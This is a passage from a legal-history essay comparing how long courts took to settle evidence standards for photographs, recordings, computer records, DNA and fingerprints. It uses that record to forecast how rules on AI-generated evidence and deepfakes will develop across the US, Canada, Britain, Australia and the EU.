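Louisiana acted much faster than the federal committee by regulating lawyers instead of evidence. Its Act 250 passed within a single legislative session and took effect on 1 August 2025. The act requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. Courts can punish a lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated and offered it without disclosing that.

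The Act does not need a definition of AI or a new test of admissibility, which may explain why it passed so easily. It works best when a lawyer can see warning signs, such as a client who cannot produce the original file. It does not change the judge's standard for admitting a disputed video, and it places no duty on people who represent themselves, as the plaintiffs did in *Mendones*.

A New York bill introduced in 2023 and again in 2025 distinguishes evidence that AI created from evidence that AI processed. To have either kind admitted, the proponent would have to show that this use of AI was reliable and accurate. Created evidence would also need substantial support from independent, admissible evidence, a requirement that Rule 707 does not have. The bill could cause trouble with ordinary phone photographs. Many phones now use AI to sharpen or combine images automatically, so courts would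 have to decide whether AI had created part of the picture.

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 11, which would have required the state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to study AI's effect on evidence and write any rules judges needed to assess claims that evidence was fake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. The council had adopted a rule on generative AI that July, but it concerns how judges and court staff use the technology in their own work. Bellin wrote in October 2026 that the states had been unable to agree on a solution.

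### Ontario, England and New South Wales

Ontario is closer than the American federal courts to adopting a general rule for civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules covering both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and it expected to have the text ready in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). The American committee now hopes to deal with the two problems together as well. Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake (Mach, 2026, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*).

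English civil courts have started with the documents that people prepare for a case. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has made recommendations on the use of AI in witness statements, in expert evidence and by people without lawyers (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). Within days, a judge told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). That instruction would help with an expert like the one in *Weber*, who could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, but it would do little about a party who hides a fabrication.

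The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, acted sooner and set stricter rules. Its practice note, released in November 2024 and in force since 3 February 2025, bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits or witness statements, because these should record what the witness knows. Experts need the court's permission before using it to draft any part of a report. The court could issue the note without a statute or a long public consultation. Enforcement depends largely on honesty, since a judge can rarely tell whether a chatbot helped with a witness's wording.

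The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for those who build and use high-risk AI systems, including systems that police and prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. It leaves national courts to decide whether evidence is admissible.

| Place | Measure | What it regulates | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Rule 707 | AI output offered without an expert | Published 2025, redrafted May 2026, not republished |
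| United States, federal | Rule 901(c) | Suspected deepfakes | Working draft, never published for comment |
| Louisiana | Act 250 | Lawyers' duty to check evidence | In force since August 2025 |
| New York | Assembly bill | Evidence that AI created or processed | Reintroduced in 2025 |
| California | Senate Bill 11 | Instruction to the courts to consider rules | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Ontario | Draft civil rules | AI-generated evidence and deepfakes | Text expected in November 2026 |
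| England and Wales | Civil Justice Council report | AI in preparing civil cases | Recommendations made |
| New South Wales | Practice note | AI in witness and expert documents | In force since February 2025 |

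## The lags side by side, and what explains them

American courts took about a century to settle how to judge sound recordings, but only twelve to fifteen years for DNA profiles from one person. Photographs, computer records and copied hard drives fall in between. Dates below are for American courts unless marked otherwise.

| Technology | Arrival | Practical use | First admission | Settled standard | Codified standard | Reopening |
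|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1839 | About 1855 | 1858 | 1881 | 1975 | 1990s, over digital images |
| Sound recordings | 1877 | About 1948 | 1906 | About 1977 | 1975 | 2020s, over cloned voices |
| Computer records | 1946 | About 1960 | 1965 | About 1975 | 1975 | 2019, in England |
| DNA profiles | 1984 | Almost at once | 1987 | 1996 to 1999 | 1989, in a few states | 2007, in Northern Ireland |
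| Digital forensics | 1984 | Same year | 2002 | About 2005 | 2017 | None so far |

Several entries are approximate. The photographs in *Luco* date from 1858 at the latest. The 1906 and 2002 admission dates come from appeal rulings, and trial judges had probably admitted phonograph cylinders and copied drives before then. *Cowley*, decided in 1881, represents a decade in which courts came to agree on photographs. The 1975 codified standard is the Federal Rules of Evidence, which cover photographs, sound and computer records in general terms.

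The lags, in years, follow from those dates.

| Technology | Arrival to first admission | Arrival to settled standard | Practical use to settled standard | Arrival to codified standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19 | 42 | 26 | 136 |
| Sound recordings | 29 | 100 | 29 | 98 |
| Computer records | 19 | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| DNA profiles | 3 | 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 | 5 |
| Digital forensics | 18 | About 20 | About 20 | 33 |

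The time taken to codify a standard is the least reliable measure of how long courts took to settle it. Photographs had no written federal rule for 136 years because judges had managed without one since the 1880s. Minnesota had a DNA statute within five years, but it settled little.

### How much depends on the dates

Courts took 100 years to settle a standard for sound recordings if the count runs from Edison's phonograph in 1877 to 1977, when two federal appeal courts replaced the McKeever list with a looser inquiry. They took 81 years if the count ends in 1958, when Judge Herlands wrote the list. Counting from 1948, when tape recorders came into practical use, gives 29 years to 1977 and 10 years to 1958. Ten years is probably too short, because in 1958 the list was one trial judge's ruling and most courts had not considered it. A hundred is misleading because for the first seventy of those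 years hardly anyone could record an ordinary conversation, so courts had very little to decide.

The lag for computer records depends less on the starting date. Their standard came 29 years after ENIAC, 24 years after the U.S. Census Bureau took delivery of the first UNIVAC in 1951, and about 15 years after ordinary firms began keeping accounts by computer, around 1960.

The lag for photographs is 35 years if counted to *Udderzook* in 1874 and 42 years if counted to *Cowley*, and the longer figure is safer. In *Udderzook*, Pennsylvania's chief justice treated photography as common knowledge. Carter notes that Alabama's supreme court took the same view a year later, ruling that a trial judge should have let the jury use a photograph to identify a lynched man. But the Texas court was much more sceptical in 1877, and the magazine Cabinet describes the status of photographic evidence as unsettled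 for much of the second half of the century.

The lag exceeds a century if the test is when courts accepted photographs from unattended cameras. In *People v. Bowley* (1963), 124 years after the daguerreotype, Justice Peters wrote that the California Supreme Court had never before had to state the theory on which it admitted photographs. Other states took longer. An Indiana appeal court first accepted the silent witness doctrine in 1979, in *Bergner v. State*, where a father's conviction for sexually abusing his daughter rested on two photographs from his darkroom. A case note published the next year, *Evidence—Adoption of the "Silent Witness Theory"*, described the doctrine as accepted "in some jurisdictions" and argued that *Bergner* was a bad case in which to adopt it. In earlier cases on X-rays and unattended cameras, courts had heard how the pictures were made and had other evidence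 that something had happened, but in *Bergner* there was no such account of the film and no other evidence of the crime.

If the doctrine settled only in the 1980s, the lag is more than 140 years counting from 1839, but perhaps fifteen counting from the spread of bank cameras around 1970. The right figure depends on whether an unattended camera counts as an old technology or a new one, which cannot be determined from the law reports.

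### Whether the delays are getting shorter

In the order the technologies arrived, the lags to a settled standard are 42, 100, 29, about 13 and about 20 years. The last three are shorter than the first two, but five cases are too few to show that courts have sped up.

Only one comparison in that list goes against the trend, since sound took longer than photographs. If dates had nothing to do with delay and the five lags were assigned to the five technologies at random, there would be 60 distinct arrangements, because DNA and digital forensics share a starting year. Four of the 60 would fit the trend at least this well, so chance would produce such a pattern about one time in fifteen. When the lags are counted from practical use, digital forensics also took longer than computer records, and 10 of the 60 arrangements, or one in six, would fit the trend at least as well.

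Even that calculation overstates the evidence for a trend, because it treats the five technologies as a fair sample. A technology can enter a list of settled standards only once its standard has settled. One that arrived in 1984 and took as long as photographs did would be settling only now, in 2026, and one that took as long as sound would settle in 2084. Any slow technology from the 1980s is therefore missing from the list, so the recent entries would have short lags even without a trend.

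The average lag leaves out methods that never won acceptance, such as the polygraph, which most American courts still exclude, and voiceprints, on which they never agreed. Both would lengthen the average if their lags had end dates. So would methods that courts accepted but that were later abandoned. FBI examiners testified for decades about the chemistry of bullet lead before the bureau gave up the technique in 2005.

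X-rays do not fit the pattern either. They were discovered in 1895, and American courts had settled how to admit them by about 1905, faster than they did for any of the five technologies.

A more modest pattern holds up better. Once people had a practical use for a technology, some court usually admitted evidence from it within a few years. X-rays took about one year, photographs and DNA about three, computer printouts about five, and fingerprints six, counting from the year the Chicago police began using them. Sound recordings do not fit, because courts heard phonograph cylinders long before recorders were common. Hard drives cannot be checked against the pattern, because nobody has a reliable date for the first police copy of one. Quick admission also does not mean that anyone had tested the method.

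### Fingerprints, accepted in 1911 and tested in 2011

In September 1910 a burglar shot Clarence Hiller dead in his house in Chicago. Someone had left the marks of four fingers in fresh paint on a porch railing. Police stopped Thomas Jennings about three-quarters of a mile away a few minutes after the shooting. The state prison had taken his fingerprints that March, and four examiners testified that the prints matched the marks on the railing.

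In *People v. Jennings* (1911), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld Jennings's death sentence. Simon Cole, who has written a history of fingerprinting, told Smithsonian Magazine that it is the earliest published American case with any discussion of fingerprint evidence and in that sense a precedent for the whole country. Counting from Francis Galton's 1892 book on fingerprints, the lag was about nineteen years, the same as for photographs.

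The judges had no accuracy studies to consult. They relied on the four witnesses, three of whom worked for police identification bureaus, and on encyclopaedias and police manuals that credited the English system with thousands of cases and no errors. They pointed out that courts already accepted photographs, X-rays and testimony about footprints. They took judicial notice of fingerprinting because it was in general and common use, although that did not show it was accurate.

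The prints were also only part of the case. Jennings had a fresh wound, a revolver that had recently been fired, and cartridges like those on Hiller's floor. New rules of evidence often come from cases like this, where the outcome does not depend on the new evidence. *Luco*, *Udderzook* and *Boyne City* were others. A court that risks little by admitting something new has less reason to examine it closely, but later courts can cite its ruling in cases where the new evidence decides the outcome.

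The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) describes how lawyers began to challenge fingerprint examiners after *Daubert* made error rates relevant in 1993, and nearly always lost. A federal appeal court in 2001 relied on testimony that the error rate was "essentially zero". Another, in 2003, noted that American courts had admitted fingerprints since at least 1911, cited no studies of their reliability, and thought that waiting for research would "make the best the enemy of the good". Some judges counted a hundred years of cross-examination as testing, but it was not, because a trial seldom reveals whether the examiner was right.

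After bombs killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him. Less than three weeks later the government admitted the error, and it eventually paid him $2 million. In 2007 a Maryland trial judge refused to let a fingerprint examiner testify to a match in a capital case, calling the method "subjective, untested, unverifiable".

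The National Academy of Sciences explained why the judge's view was reasonable. An examiner decides whether a mark is clear enough to use, compares its ridges with those of a known print, and judges whether they agree. American examiners don't have to find a fixed number of matching features. A second examiner then checks the result but may already know the first examiner's answer. The Academy accepted that careful comparison could plausibly work, but called claims of a zero error rate "not scientifically plausible".

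According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), the Mayfield error led the FBI to set up a review committee, which in 2006 recommended testing examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew. The results came out in 2011, a century after *Jennings*.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 working examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Each pair contained a latent print, the kind people leave by accident, and a print taken from a known person. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. To make the other 224 pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar-looking prints from different people. Examiners could judge the latent print unusable, declare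 a match, rule one out, or call the comparison inconclusive. They made 17,121 decisions in total.

In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, five examiners made six false matches, about one in 680. Missed matches were far more common: examiners wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of all examiners in the study did so at least once. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. Four of the five marks that produced false matches were on galvanised metal, where the powder had often reversed light and dark.

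Most of the study's examiners volunteered, and all knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they had no colleague to check their work, and the pairs were harder than many in ordinary casework. The error rate is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly matched, not one wrong answer in every thousand declared matches, as the National Institute of Justice describes it. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the suspects really left the print, which nobody knows for real cases.

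*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) supports the low figure. It analysed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners to comparisons drawn from a newer, larger FBI database, which yields closer lookalikes. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and one person made most of those errors.

Prosecutors used the 2011 results almost at once. A judge cited the six errors in 4,083 comparisons when he refused to exclude fingerprint evidence against Donny Love, who organised the bombing of San Diego's federal courthouse. Judges can also use a measured error rate to limit what a witness may say. In a 2019 firearms case, *United States v. Shipp*, a judge read a similar study as showing that examiners might wrongly match a bullet or cartridge case to a gun once in 46 examinations. He let the examiner testify only that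 the marks were consistent with the defendant's gun.

The Illinois judges of 1911 were probably right to think fingerprints useful, but they had no way of knowing it, because the support for fingerprints came from practitioners who vouched for their own method. Bite marks reached courts with the same kind of support, and in *Swinton* DNA later excluded the man a dentist had matched to the marks.

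The gap between admission and testing was much shorter for DNA. The *Castro* hearing exposed the laboratory's mistakes two years after the Andrews trial, and the first national report followed in 1992. The gap was about twenty years for digital forensics, from *Cook* in 2002 to NIST's tests of examiners in 2022.

### What made the difference

Five explanations recur in these histories: how common and cheap the technology was, whether judges had a familiar analogy, how strong the opponents were, whether outside scientists reviewed the method, and whether an agency pushed for it. The table omits the first, which the dates above already cover.

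| Technology | Ready analogy | Strong early opponents | Outside scientific review | Organisation pressing for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Maps and drawings | In some disputes over wills | None | None |
| Sound recordings | Photographs, telephone calls | Few | 1974, of a single tape | None at first |
| Computer records | Account books | Few | None before courts agreed | Businesses in general |
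| DNA profiles | Weak | From 1988 | 1992 and 1996 | FBI and two companies |
| Digital forensics | Duplicate documents | Few | Tools from about 2000, the field in 2022 | Police forces |
| Fingerprints | Footprints | None until the 1990s | 2009 | Police forces |

The time a technology took to come into everyday use explains most of the difference in how quickly courts settled a standard. The lags range from 12 to 100 years when measured from a technology's arrival, but only from 12 to 29 when measured from its practical use. Courts rule only on the questions that lawyers bring them, and Carter quotes a writer of 1895 who remarked that photography was many years old before any attorney had the "temerity" to ask for a ruling. *Photographic Evidence*, a web page that the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin maintained, reports that photographs became frequent in American trials only in the 1880s. The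 standard settled in the same decade. The argument is partly circular for photographs, because the date for the start of their practical use, about 1855, comes from their first appearances in court. The dates for tape recorders and business computers come from use outside court and support the same conclusion.

An analogy to something familiar helps courts admit new kinds of evidence. American judges could compare computer printouts to account books, and they accepted printouts in only about five years. But an analogy does not guarantee that the standard will be settled quickly. The Michigan court likened the phonograph to the telephone in 1906, some seventy years before the standard was settled. Courts can also admit evidence quickly without an analogy. DNA had no close precedent and reached a jury in three years.

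Analogies matter more for the questions they lead courts to overlook. A judge who treats a computer printout like a ledger may never ask whether the program added correctly, the kind of question that mattered in the Horizon cases. DNA evidence similarly gained credibility by comparison with fingerprints. The National Academy of Sciences observes that people called it "DNA fingerprinting" to suggest that it was just as reliable, and that the lack of validation for fingerprints became clear only when scientists began validating DNA.

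Strong opponents are rare in criminal cases. Peter Neufeld, one of the defence lawyers in *Castro*, counted federal appeals in the seven years after *Daubert*, and the National Academy of Sciences quotes his figures. Defendants challenged the prosecution's experts in 67 appeals. The government lost six of these, and only one of those losses led to the reversal of a conviction. When defendants appealed because a judge had excluded their own expert, they lost 44 of 54 appeals. Civil defendants, by contrast, won most of their challenges.

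Neufeld campaigned on the subject, and published appeals are a skewed sample because nobody appeals when a judge excludes a prosecution expert and the jury acquits. Still, the National Academy of Sciences agreed that prosecutors usually have better access to experts than defendants do, and that appeal judges seem more willing to second-guess scientific evidence in civil cases than in criminal ones. Both findings help explain why police methods like fingerprinting could go so long without a serious test.

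Determined opposition may not slow settlement. DNA evidence faced the hardest early challenges and still settled faster than the other four. Lawyers found the weak points while laboratories were still writing their procedures, so the laboratories could fix them. But this is only one case, and DNA also had an advantage that didn't come from the legal challenges. The National Academy of Sciences points out that medical research, funded by the National Institutes of Health and others, had laid the groundwork, so plenty of qualified scientists had no stake in convictions. In 1911, hardly anyone outside the police knew enough about fingerprints to contradict the examiners.

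The value of an outside scientific body seems to depend on when it reports. The two reports on DNA arrived while judges were still divided, and although the 1992 report prolonged the argument over statistics, the 1996 report largely ended it. The 1979 report on voiceprints also came out while courts were undecided, but they never agreed. When the 2009 report came out, American courts had been admitting fingerprints for 98 years, and they continued to do so. But the research changed. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) notes that much of the work supporting fingerprint examination dates from after the 2009 report, and in 2014 *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* still called systematic study of its accuracy "a very recent development".

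Agencies that want a method adopted can speed up its admission, because they train the experts, pay for the laboratories and choose the first cases. Their support does not always bring about a settlement, however. Voiceprints had federal money and help from the Michigan state police but did not win general acceptance. The National Academy of Sciences thought the conflict of interest serious enough to ask Congress for a National Institute of Forensic Science independent of any law enforcement agency, but Congress did not create one. The FBI, the agency with the greatest interest in fingerprints, paid for the test of that method. Two of its scientists were on Ulery's team, and its reputation helped persuade examiners to take part. The bureau had relied on fingerprints for most of a century before it commissioned the study, which it did only after arresting the wrong man.

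## Whether past delays predict how fast courts and regulators will adapt to AI

American courts took between 12 and 29 years to settle a standard for each of the five technologies after it came into practical use. These lags allow a rough forecast for deepfakes. If deepfakes are a technology of the same sort, their lag is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among the six. Four of those six places lie between the shortest and longest past lags, so there is a two in three chance that courts will settle a standard between 2029 and 2046, counting from 2017. There is a one in six chance of an earlier date and a one in six chance of a later one.

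The forecast depends on which past technologies are included. Courts took about ten years to settle standards for X-ray evidence, and American courts still disagreed about voiceprints after 41. With both included, there is a 50% chance that courts will settle standards for AI evidence between 2029 and 2046, a 25% chance of an earlier date, and a 25% chance of a later one. The forecast also depends on whether AI is comparable to these technologies at all, which lawyers dispute.

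### Theories of legal delay

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as new machines, and the changes in customs and laws needed to adapt to it. His fullest example was industrial accidents. An injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, which suited farms and small workshops. Factories and railways injured far more people, and employers could avoid paying by showing, for instance, that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn thought the United States had needed automatic compensation by sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had adopted it by about 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

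Ogburn's starting date was a judgement. Nobody had counted industrial accidents in 1870, so he took a rate from 1913, about one death a year per thousand men, and applied it to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he considered enough to justify a law. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea of cultural lag, records that critics attacked the idea as subjective and says it survived partly because it resembled objective measurement. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object that "catching up" is a series of decisions about what an ideal society would be like. A lag that ends at a settled standard is easier to date than Ogburn's, but its length doesn't show whether the standard was any good. For example, American courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for a century before anyone measured how often examiners were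 wrong.

Ogburn's account of the causes has held up better. He argued that change was slow because state legislatures met only every two years and because the people who needed the change were not the ones who would pay for it. Ignorance doesn't explain the delay, since Germany had adopted workers' compensation in 1884. Evidence law has both of the problems he identified. Most stages of a federal rule change happen once a year, and defendants need testing that prosecutors and laboratories would have to fund.

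David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The federal rules committee faced the first problem when it drafted a deepfake rule with hardly any cases to learn from. The National Academy of Sciences faced the second in 2009, when it criticised fingerprint methods that courts had long accepted.

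*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that controlling technological risks takes legal authority, administrative capacity and political support as well as knowledge. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments. His own answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct later.

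In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues argued that technology is developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. They called this the "pacing problem" and argued that it leaves some issues under outdated rules and others with no oversight. The record of evidence standards doesn't show courts slowing down, though it is too short to show them speeding up.

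### Four problems under one name

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) objects to describing law and technology as being in a race. She identifies four separate problems behind the complaint that law lags technology, and the law of evidence has examples of all four.

1. A new activity may need a rule of its own. Until somebody could fake a video cheaply, nobody needed a rule about it.
2. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is hearsay.
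3. An existing rule may cover too much or too little. The business-records rule suited ledgers, and many courts altered it to admit printouts.
4. The reason for a rule may have disappeared. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, since nobody could prove otherwise. Courts were using blood tests in paternity suits from the 1930s, but the rule did not let them disprove the husband's paternity until 1980.

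These problems take different amounts of time to solve. Judges can often solve the second and third in a single appeal, as they did with printouts. The first and fourth tend to require action by a legislature, particularly when the outdated rule is a statute. The California rule remained in force for about half a century after the reason for it had disappeared.

AI evidence raises all four problems at once, so a single figure for its lag would leave out a lot. New York's highest court addressed the fourth problem in *Matter of M.S.*, holding that matching furniture no longer authenticates a video. The court could drop the old inference without a new statute because the authentication rules don't prescribe a method of proof.

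Bennett Moses also doubts that careful drafting can make a law last. A law requiring anti-lock brakes goes out of date when somebody invents better brakes. A law setting a maximum stopping distance lasts longer, but it would treat a car unfairly if the car kept people safe in some other way. A law telling manufacturers to preserve human life would cover every future car but give them almost no guidance. Rule 702, which calls for "reliable principles and methods", is also very general. This helps explain why it has applied to everything from burst tires to DNA software, and why judges keep disagreeing about what it requires.

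### Learning by waiting

Some lawyers think delay is useful. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, argues that law can keep up with technology and is often well ahead of it. Dickinson (2026) sees a pattern, from the printing press to deepfakes, in which people respond to an invention with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the resulting laws protect established firms and replace old general principles with brittle rules, and that the common law's general tools are already adequate. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, one of Bennett Moses's examples, is the kind of statute he has in mind. Congress wrote it to compensate copyright owners for copying on digital tape, but it did not cover the copying that soon moved to the internet.

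The history of evidence law gives this view some support. Courts managed digital photographs without a special rule, and the UK Parliament repealed its special rule for computer evidence, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after fifteen years.

Judges learn from cases only when somebody discovers the mistake. The lawyers in *Castro* found it because they had expert help and could see the films. Courts learned almost nothing from hundreds of Horizon prosecutions while defendants could not get the error logs. They also cannot learn from a fake video that deceives everyone. Waiting therefore makes more sense for AI output that both sides know about and can test than for deepfakes.

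### Does AI belong with the earlier technologies?

The best reason to expect the old pattern to continue is that courts have already been deciding AI cases without new rules. The judges in *Puloka* and *Weber* used the century-old Frye test, the judge in *Mendones* used her power to punish misconduct, and the Arizona court in *Horcasitas* used ordinary principles of fair sentencing. Courts have also long dealt with forgeries such as false signatures, retouched photographs and spliced tapes, mostly by requiring a witness who would face questions. When a party openly presents output as a program's work, judges applying the existing standard for expert testimony already ask most of the right questions about data, testing and error.

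Four objections deserve separate answers, because they are not equally strong.

The most commonly cited difference between AI and earlier technologies is how fast AI changes. Suppose a company replaces its program every six months. A federal rule needs at least 28 months from publication to take effect, and by then the company would have replaced the program four times. A rule requiring reliable methods would apply to the fifth version as easily as to the first, but tests of the earlier versions would be out of date. The FBI's study of fingerprint examiners took five years from recommendation to results. That delay is tolerable for fingerprints because they stay the same, but a five-year study of a program would describe a version that nobody uses any more.

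Programs can also change after validation. This is a mild problem for DNA software, because a laboratory installs a particular version and can record which one it used. But when a service runs on its maker's computers, the maker may change it without telling the laboratory, and the opposing party may have no way to run the old version. Such a service can be inconsistent even at a single moment, as the judge in *Weber* found when Copilot gave three different answers on three computers. This objection is serious, but a rule requiring parties to keep the version, settings and input would answer much of it.

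AI has made recordings much easier to fabricate, which looks like the greatest change. Editing a tape took equipment and patience, whereas a litigant can now produce a false recording at home in minutes. But parties have always been able to invent a conversation in the witness box, and courts have relied on cross-examination to deal with that. The new difficulty is that a fabricated video can be as persuasive as an independent record, yet nobody can cross-examine it. The other side can question the person who offers it, but someone who found the clip on a website may honestly know nothing about its origin.

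Secrecy is the weakest of the four reasons to treat AI differently. The makers of DNA software kept their code secret, and most courts accepted their programs anyway because they had been tested on known samples. Those courts may have been too generous to the companies, but their decisions suggest that secrecy will not stop courts from settling on a standard.

Past delays are a fairly good guide to how quickly courts will adapt to evidence openly presented as AI output, but a poor guide for deepfakes. Courts can ask for proof that software for interpreting faces or voices works, as they did with DNA testing. A deepfake's maker, however, is trying to defeat whatever check the court applies. Earlier technologies had forgers too, but tests for tape splices stayed useful for decades, while deepfake detection programs lose accuracy on the next generation of fakes. Courts could still settle on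 a procedure, such as which side must produce what evidence first, even if they never have a dependable test for deepfakes.

### Judging afterwards and setting duties in advance

Delay has different effects in evidence law and in regulation. A judge has to admit or exclude a disputed video even if no one has written a rule for it, so when evidence law lags, judges in neighbouring courtrooms give different answers, some of them wrong. A regulator sets duties before any harm occurs, and a company need not perform them until they apply. Regulation also affects evidence, because a defendant can contest a face match much more effectively if the law required the program's maker to keep records when the match was made.

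The European Union's AI Act shows how long the second kind of rule can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the proposal already listed the administration of justice as a high-risk use, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*. The legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the Council's final vote to May 2024. The later dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects a 2026 amendment.

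| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | |
| Final vote in the Council | 21 May 2024 | 3 years 1 month |
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Transparency rules apply and enforcement starts | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
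| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | 2 December 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

The second-to-last row matters most to the courts because National Law Review lists law enforcement among the postponed uses. If that date holds, the duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. The earliest the American federal committee can produce a rule on AI evidence is just over six years after it began its study. Neither process is quick, but the similar timing is probably a coincidence because the two jobs are so different.

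Late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities caused most of the latest postponement, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law. Bennett Moses had recommended that legislatures set broad goals and leave the details to expert bodies, which can usually update rules faster, but in this case the expert bodies held up the law. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the standards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, legislators chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty but leave standards bodies that have already missed one deadline with another to meet.

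The Act also had to change while it was still new. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* explains that the Commission wanted a technology-neutral definition of AI. The Commission's proposal gave chatbots only minimal transparency duties, but ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and the final Act included separate duties for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment added the ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, because such systems had spread since 2024. The neutral definition did not prevent either revision, much as Bennett Moses predicted.

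Legislators were faster when they had a narrow task and a deadline. On 19 November 2025, Euronews (2025) reported the Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal eight months later and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules had been due to apply.

Under the EU's AI rules, a company that has put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply may generally keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. This is a sensible way to handle tools that change after approval, but it also gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid improvements. Nobody will know which effect is stronger until after December 2027.

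### Ways to shorten the delay

Courts have tried most of the remedies that reformers suggest, and the results are uneven.

Expert panels can be quick. The specialists who examined the Nixon tape reported in about six months, but they had only one tape and one machine to study. National panels on whole methods have a mixed record, because they can assess existing evidence but can't make up for missing studies. The 1996 report on DNA could draw on measurements from many populations, but the 1979 report on voiceprints had no test of accuracy across realistic cases to rely on.

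Independent testing has the best record, for both fingerprint examiners and forensic software, but it is harder to apply to AI because new versions come out so quickly. NIST has partly solved this for face recognition with a continuing test to which developers can submit new programs as they finish them. However, each score applies only to the program submitted, and a police force may be running an older one on much worse pictures. As a cheaper addition, each laboratory could keep a fixed set of samples with known answers and rerun the test after every update.

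Money for defence experts probably helps, but the evidence is a few cases that the challengers won, such as *Castro* and the *Bates* litigation over Horizon. Funding without access to the records would leave many defendants in Seema Misra's position, with an expert who could not get all the data he asked for.

None of the evidence standards described here had an expiry date, so there is no direct evidence on how well one would work. An expiry date would force somebody to review the rule, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. Nobody had to revisit the strict handwriting rule of 1854, and it survived in the American federal courts until 1975. However, an expiry date could also leave courts with no rule if the replacement ran late, and rules about AI tend to run late.

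Requiring that a rule be reviewed carries less risk. The AI Act requires this for its list of banned practices, which gained its first additions two years after the Act came into force. The provisional ceiling principle for DNA evidence worked similarly, and a second committee withdrew it after four years.

Guidance for judges is the fastest remedy. Judge Grimm's checklist for electronic evidence required no rule change, and the New South Wales practice note on generative AI took effect less than three months after its release. Guidance is less effective when it asks judges to exclude evidence they are used to admitting, since many disregarded the 2000 amendment to Rule 702 even though it was binding. Training is unlikely to teach judges to recognise fakes by eye, since legal training made no difference in the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier. It could teach them what to ask for, such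 as the original file, the device that made it and the version of any program that processed it.
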